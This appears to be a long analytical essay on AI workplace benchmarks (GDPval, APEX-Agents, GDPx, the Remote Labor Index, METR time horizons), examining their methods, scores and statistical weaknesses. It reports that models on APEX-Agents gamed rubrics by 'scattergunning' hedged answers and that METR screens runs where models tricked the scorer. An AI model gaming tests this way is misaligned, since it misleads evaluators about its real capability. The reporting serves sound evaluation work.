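For their June 2026 paper, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett and colleagues had one model write the same statistical program 20 times. They also criticize benchmarks such as GDPval in general, arguing that models may have seen the tasks in training, that average scores hide how much a model's work varies, and that counting right and wrong answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are.

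The objection that models may have trained on the test tasks was weak in 2025 and is stronger now. Professionals wrote the GDPval tasks for the benchmark, so the first models that OpenAI tested are unlikely to have seen them. Anyone can now get the prompts and reference files for the 220 public tasks. There is no answer key to memorise, because a judge compares whole pieces of work, but a developer could still train a model on the tasks or on close imitations. Patwardhan and colleagues do not discuss this risk among the benchmark's limitations.

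GDPval accounts for variability better than the benchmarks Perrett and colleagues describe in general, because OpenAI ran each model three times on every task. But the headline rate averages the runs, so an 85% win-or-tie rate could come from a model that always loses on the same 15% of tasks or from one that has a 15% chance of losing on any task. The first model would be much more useful, because its buyer could learn which tasks not to give it.

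The third objection is partly right. GDPval's judges compare two pieces of work rather than marking answers right or wrong, but the win-or-tie rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues examined severity separately in a follow-up on GPT-5's losses. Experts called about 3% of these losses catastrophic, or roughly one in 55 of all the model's deliverables. The catastrophic category includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

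The paper acknowledges that its cost estimate excludes catastrophic mistakes. These could cancel the $54 per task that GPT-5 saved on average. For example, if a catastrophic mistake costs $30,000 and the reviewer misses one in ten (both figures are invented), the expected loss is about $55 per task. However, professionals also make expensive mistakes, and the paper does not measure how often.

Perrett and colleagues' experiment is only a limited test of GDPval's claims, because their human competitors were PhD-level statisticians entering a specialist contest, a higher standard than GDPval's experienced professional. They state that language models "cannot reason", which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Their evidence of wild variation is sound for the model they tested. But the biggest difference between GDPval and a job is probably that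 GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and nobody to consult, and Patwardhan and colleagues say so more clearly than their critics do.

### APEX-Agents, where the model has to find the instructions

APEX-Agents includes some of the disorder of office work that GDPval leaves out. It comes from Mercor, a company that employs professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. Practising professionals from banks, consultancies and law firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Skadden spent five to ten days creating each of 33 "worlds", according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes each world as a simulated project with its own messages, spreadsheets and documents, averaging more than 160 files. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Typical tasks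 include reviewing a contract, valuing a company in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey results. Most require a written answer, and the rest require a new or edited file.

An AI judge marks the result against a rubric that a professional wrote. The main score, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the model meets every item in the rubric in a single attempt. This is stricter than the average share of items met.

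When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. By February, the top score was 30%. In late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%. Mercor had changed the test since February, so this two-and-a-half-fold rise cannot be attributed to better models alone.

The change was a response to a trick that Mercor calls scattergunning. The rubrics checked only whether a correct answer appeared, so a model could improve its chances by giving several. For example, a task might require valuing a company using either the average or the median of comparable firms, and a model could submit both valuations. Mercor noticed in July that models were doing this aggressively, and removed or withheld their scores.

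*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, September 2026) announced a revised version with a new judge that gives no credit for hedged answers. The revision also cut the set to 80 tasks per field, repaired the tools and added missing information to the files, so that every task has one right answer that a careful reader can find. The new judge should lower scores and the clearer tasks should raise them, and Bennett and colleagues report that scores rose overall.

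Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the tasks in version 1.1. Mercor's page on the older, 480-task version lists it at 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. In law it ranked below the third-place model, which scored 66.5%. With equal numbers of tasks in each field, its overall score on the older version can't have been higher than about 62.5%, so it scored at least six points higher on the new one. The real difference may be larger, because the older page ranks models by the average share of rubric items met, which is normally higher than Pass@1.

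The 30% and the 75.5% are therefore not comparable. Comparisons within version 1.1 are safer. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 65.8%, and by late October Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, a gain of almost 17 points on the same test in about three months. The stated margins are four to five points either way, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

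Scores from other testers need the same care. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used the benchmark to compare ways of giving tools to a model. It used its own scaffold and each model's default reasoning effort, whereas Mercor's scores come from models at maximum effort, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Version 1.1 provides better evidence on dependability than most benchmarks because Bennett and colleagues ran the tasks four times and counted those that a model passed every time. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. Some failures occurred because models did not look for information. The prompt told them that they could find relevant details in the files and messages, but GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93%. On some tasks, the same model found and made sense of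 the relevant messages in one run and never opened them in another.

### GDPx and the choice of tasks

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark covering 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. The best model scored 12%, a few weeks after Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% on APEX-Agents. Nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. The best all-round model on GDPx was Claude Opus 5.5, which had passed 73.5% of the banking, consulting and law tasks in APEX-Agents.

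The two results are compatible because the designers chose their tasks for different purposes. Kan and colleagues wanted a test that would separate the strongest models, and they describe how hard it is to write finance and cybersecurity tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. A task that models already do well is useless for that purpose, even if thousands of people do it for a living.

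A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on which tasks the test's designers choose. Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on 600 routine ones, 50% of the time on 250 harder ones, and 10% of the time on the remaining 150. The model would score about 71% on a random sample of all the tasks, 35% if the designers left out the routine ones, and 10% if they kept only those it usually fails.

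A score gives the share of work that AI can do only if the tasks are a fair sample of the work. GDPval comes closer to a fair sample than GDPx, but it also filtered its tasks. It used a model to flag any that looked too simple, which would tend to lower the scores. It also required that another member of the occupation be able to complete the task with the information provided, which would tend to raise them.

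Selecting tasks because current models fail them can also exaggerate later progress. A model with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail three trial runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that look impossible during selection are only difficult. Later models may improve quickly on these tasks without improving as much on ordinary work.

GDPx also selects its fields differently. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make very profitable use of the best models, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. They consider GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models, partly because it predates the common use of AI agents. That complaint is reasonable if the aim is to rank the best models, but less persuasive for learning about office work, much of which takes place in the sectors that GDPx omits.

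Some low scores reflect safety restrictions rather than a lack of ability. Safety filters sometimes stop Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowers their totals, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those fields. A refusal is still as unhelpful as a failure to a customer who needs the work.

### How much work the benchmarks cover

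Together, benchmarks of this kind test only a small part of what people do for a living. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 of them with the 18,797 tasks in O*NET. An AI model matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 4.9%. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

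These figures probably understate the benchmarks' coverage of work that AI could do. O*NET includes physical jobs, which no test of office software could cover. Mercor also left out saturated benchmarks and limited the number for each group of occupations, so its list will miss some tasks. Mercor calls the results provisional. The estimate of hours relies on a language model's guesses about how long people spend on each task.

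Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps in benchmark coverage, because it sells custom evaluations and training data to AI developers and offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licence. It publishes its method, though, and its count is not the only evidence of gaps. OpenAI describes GDPval as covering most of the general work activities in its occupations, and the public tasks do include 26 of O*NET's 41 activities. But they include only 208 of the 1,470 individual tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%.

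The gaps are also uneven across occupations. Benchmark designers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The benchmarks in Mercor's list test many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

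## Complete freelance projects judged against paid work

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It consists of projects that freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients, whereas professionals wrote the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents specially for those benchmarks. Scale AI says the two organizations chose freelance work because it gives the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own.

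To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and collected 550 projects. After filtering these and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise the averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The freelancers reported most of these figures themselves.

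Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the freelancer's version was good enough for a client to accept. This selection makes the human score 100%, although people who hire freelancers sometimes get work they can't use.

### From the brief to the verdict

In one project, a client wants five short animations to market a new earbud design. The animations must show the silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, the charging case, and the left and right markings. The client supplies five still images. The AI agent has to work out the 3D shapes of the earbuds and case from these images, keep them the same in every clip, and return the five clips and the 3D models. It is instructed not to ask questions.

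Evaluators then open the agent's files and the freelancer's in a web viewer that can display video and 3D models. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a rubric for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The evaluators therefore judge the work as a whole, deciding whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, they forgive similar ones in the agent's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share that pass.

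GPT-5 failed the earbuds project. Mazeika and colleagues include its attempt among their examples of unsuccessful work but do not give the evaluators' reasons. In another project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier models' attempts, but still unprofessional because of its crude, rounded prongs.

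The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success and rechecked 50 random comparisons, finding no work in that sample that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. Unlike GDPval's judges, the evaluators know which work is the AI's, and their training warns them about common AI flaws. This may make them stricter, or better at finding real faults.

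### Scores since October 2025

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so each extra success adds about 0.4 percentage points.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
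| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, revised to 15.8% | 35 of 218, then about 38 of 240 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first score for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. The Center for AI Safety now gives the rate as 15.8%, which would fit three successes among the missing 22, but it does not explain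 the change.

The October scores come from the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. The November score comes from Anthropic, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The scores are comparable only if the scaffold, budget and judging were the same in both months. If they were, the best rate nearly doubled in under three weeks. Better vision may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the model's improvements and much of the RLI is visual work.

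Hinchcliffe calculates that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting this forward. The trend can't continue for long, because a second doubling from 41.3% would exceed 100%. Newer models also don't always do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects (1.25%), half as many as Manus had completed at the launch.

### What was wrong with the rejected work

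Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations of the first agents. The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
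| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Many of these failures happened because the agents could not check their own work. An agent that only writes the code for a game or 3D model may miss problems that a person would notice by playing the game or turning the model around. The early successes were mostly in work that needed less of this checking, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making sound effects for a retro video game, designing logos and advertisements, and writing reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed with an interactive web chart.

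By July, animations were smoother and floor plans more accurate, although the Center for AI Safety published no new breakdown of failures. One client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model.

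AI judges tend to miss such things. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which humans had found an average automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, two to three times what humans had found for those two models. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI judges may therefore be good enough to tell which of two models is better, as in GDPval-AA, but not how close a model is to professional standards.

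### How much of the rise comes from the scaffold

The first scores may have been too low because of under-elicitation. One scaffold let models use a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, but by default it stopped after an hour, while the projects took people 29 hours on average. Other models worked through a command line, with tools for generating images, speech and video. Mazeika and colleagues mention no preinstalled suite of professional design software, though an agent with a command line could in principle install some itself. The choice of scaffold mattered, since GPT-5 completed four projects through the command line but only two on the desktop. The researchers expected better-integrated scaffolds to improve the results.

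Many agents apparently stopped because they treated poor work as finished. Money did not limit them, since attempts cost $2.34 on average and no model reached the $30 limit.

For the July results, the Center for AI Safety changed the setup to avoid understating what the models could do. Each model ran in its developer's scaffold, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, video, audio and design. It had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. The spending limit rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center also added a critic agent that opened the files and checked them against the brief. The first agent kept revising until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out.

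These changes largely resolve the objection for the newer models, but they make the old and new scores hard to compare, because the Center changed the models and the setup at the same time and did not report a score for an older model in the new setup in its announcement. Readers of the leaderboard could easily have missed the change, because in July Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed the new scores below a description of the old method, including the $30 limit.

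Fable 5 probably outscored Opus 4.8 because it is a better model. Both ran in Claude Code with the same programs, time limit and critic, and Fable 5 completed about 18 more projects. It had three times the budget, but it also cost more per unit of text.

Opus 4.8 completed ten more projects than Opus 4.6, but that gain could come from the model, the setup or both. The setup could also account for more than ten of the 28 projects gained between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, because Fable 5 might have lost much of its advantage in the old setup, a one-hour session without design software. Running Fable 5 in the old setup, or Opus 4.6 in the new one, would make the setup's effect much clearer.

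Whether an improvement comes from the model or the software around it matters for forecasts, though a client has no reason to care. Raising the time limit from one hour to 24 may have produced a large gain, but evaluators can't repeat that gain by giving agents another 23 hours if most of them already finish in time.

### Whether an attempt pays for itself

The larger budgets also make failed attempts more expensive. Suppose a client always tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer when it fails. On an average $633 project, a 15.8% chance of success is worth $100, so the attempt saves money only if the model's fee and the cost of checking the result total less than that. The spending limit alone was $150. At Fable 5.2's reported success rate, the break-even point would be about $261.

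Even these figures overstate automation if agents succeed mainly on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. Its six successes were worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287 each.

Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, autoflation, is the fall in the total cost of the projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it assumes the buyer knows in advance which projects an agent can do.

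### Which freelance work the index includes

The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. This is partly deliberate, because earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories on the grounds that AI could already do many of the projects. As with GDPx, this exclusion lowers the estimate of how much of the work AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of the market and Fable 5 could do 80% of it (both figures are invented), including it would raise the model's rate from 16% to 29%.

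The index probably also has too little software work. Mazeika and colleagues compared their mix of projects with a list of Upwork's categories, which counts a rare specialty as much as a common one. They acknowledge that the actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards software. They have better evidence on project length, because 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers had about the same average completion time as the projects in the index.

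The 240 projects exclude work that depends on contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, work done in teams, and work on a client's live systems. An agent that completed every project could still be worse than people at these kinds of work.

### GPT-5.5 on office tasks and on freelance projects

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 6.25% of the projects on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so length probably doesn't explain the gap, even though the average RLI project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. For example, current models can finish hours of coding in minutes, but transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, is still too hard for them.

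The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many RLI projects end in something a person has to watch, listen to or rotate on a screen, and the first agents were bad at checking that kind of output.

Many projects also require several results to be right. The earbuds client ordered five clips and two 3D models. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it would get all seven right only 32% of the time. Mistakes within a project often have the same cause, so the real figure would probably be higher, but still below 85%.

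Differences in the instructions may matter too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed task descriptions with the vaguer briefs real freelancers receive. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose files contained everything needed to finish the work, and standardized the format of the briefs. Brand and Burnham consider the tasks in both benchmarks well defined and relatively self-contained.

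In one respect the RLI is harder than real freelance work, because the agent can't communicate with the client. A freelancer can ask what the client wants, send a draft and fix whatever the client dislikes. Fable 5 got feedback only from an AI critic, and it might have made a better ring if a client had complained about the prongs.

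## The length of task an AI can finish

On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. On software tasks, however, models do much worse as tasks get longer. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this pattern in a widely cited measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, or at another stated rate. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a working week.

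Hours are easier to understand than points on an index, but they are also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing people and running agents

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A task of a few minutes might involve looking up a fact, while a longer one might involve training a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with complete instructions, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

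METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 29% of tasks without a reliable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

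Next, METR tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, picks a scaffold, and runs the model on every task in the main set, usually six or eight times. Staff then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and for runs that stopped because the model had used up its text allowance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes people, the model's predicted chance of success is

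1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The 50% time horizon is *h*, and the slope, *β*, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and failures. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1 ÷ √*n*. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

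The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Going from one hour to two should add as much difficulty for the AI as going from 10 hours to 20.

### A two-hour horizon, worked through

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The formula then gives odds of success (successes per failure) equal to the horizon divided by the task's length.

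| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter. With a slope of 0.5, a model with the same two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of seven and a half minutes.

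Some buyers can accept a success rate below 50%, and others need more than 80%. On GDPval, trying GPT-5 first saved time if its work passed more than 28% of the time. The model in the example reaches that rate on tasks that take a person up to about five hours. A buyer who cannot check the work and needs it to be right 99% of the time could give the same model only tasks that take a person up to about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

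A 50% success rate, like a win-or-tie rate on GDPval, could come from failing the same tasks every time or from failing unpredictably. METR found a mixture of both. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

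Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if repeated runs had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the model and the task's length.

### From minutes to a working week

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth.

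In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
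| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR had also switched scaffold software, but it attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to chance.

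The trend became steeper because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. The doubling time also depends on the starting date. It was 89 days for models from 2024 onwards, and still about seven months for the whole period since 2019. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold.

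All of these doubling times are evidence of rapid growth, but the two versions share 155 tasks (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026), so version 1.1 does not independently confirm the original trend.

By early 2026, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the best models. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with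 a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a new set that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used this set for an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

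A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for the period since 2023, so the drop from seven months doesn't indicate a sudden acceleration in late 2026. Astra's figure of "a week" also fits the earlier estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out about seven months before it. Seven months of growth at the new rate would turn 12 hours into about 46. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, and the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so "a week" is a rougher figure than "an hour" was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

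### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's earlier tasks all had results that a program could check. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest on tasks where a program can tell success from failure. Coding and mathematics are the main examples of such tasks. A test made up of them may therefore overstate how good models are at other work, such as choosing a new direction for research.

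For the November update, METR added several tasks that depend on judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

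Models did improve at the first task. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR found none of the designs useful, so the bar was presumably lower than the standard for actual use.

There are few judgment tasks, and METR's staff may have been unusually demanding because they were marking proposals in their own specialty. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' tasks also suggest that real research work is harder for models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to calculate horizons far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

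The judgment tasks also show a limit of the method. To calculate a time horizon, METR needs many tasks of different lengths and a clear line between success and failure. Reviewers can say that an evaluation design is weak, but no one can tell from a handful of such verdicts whether models are a month or five years behind people.

### What happens when the analysis changes

The time horizon depends on a statistical model as well as on test results, and several researchers have checked how much the estimate changes when they alter that model. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's Alexander Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, because estimates for the strongest models are based on the fewest hard tasks.

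In one experiment, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. METR's curve normally predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. It can fit a few such failures only by becoming flatter overall, which raises the predicted chance of success on very long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

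Barry then tried about ten other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted unseen results used the same slope for every model. METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. When Barry left these out, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar problems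 elsewhere, so contamination is not the most likely explanation. Barry considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty. It often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published intervals already include this uncertainty.

#### Errors in the human times

The published intervals do not account for errors in the human times, which are also large. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that look longest are therefore shorter tasks whose times were overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

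Discarding people's failed attempts lowers the measured time horizon. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish in three hours while the other two give up after six. METR records three hours, although the task would take a typical member of the group longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

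ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons, which widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. That calculation treats the errors as independent from task to task. If instead all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Nobody has shown that METR's times contain such an error, so the factor indicates only how wrong the levels could be.

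The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If three successive models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and all the human times should be 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 2.3, 9.2 and 36.8 hours. Each model's horizon is still four times the previous one's, so the doubling time is the same.

This protection disappears if the error grows with the length of the task. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, in which case a typical professional would need longer than the recorded time, especially on the long tasks. Suppose the recorded horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If a typical professional would need 32 hours for the "16-hour" tasks, the horizon doubled five times in those 16 months, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for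 this bias and has asked METR for the data.

#### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To test whether difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the same 228 tasks. The straight line was close to correct over most of the range, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

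As a result, equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain in predictive accuracy came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the correction mostly affects estimates for models from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

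Other work supports the straight line as an approximation. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI results, found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's data. But neither analysis covers tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat stretches among longer tasks. If tasks of 40 and 200 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would be enough to raise the horizon from one working week to five.

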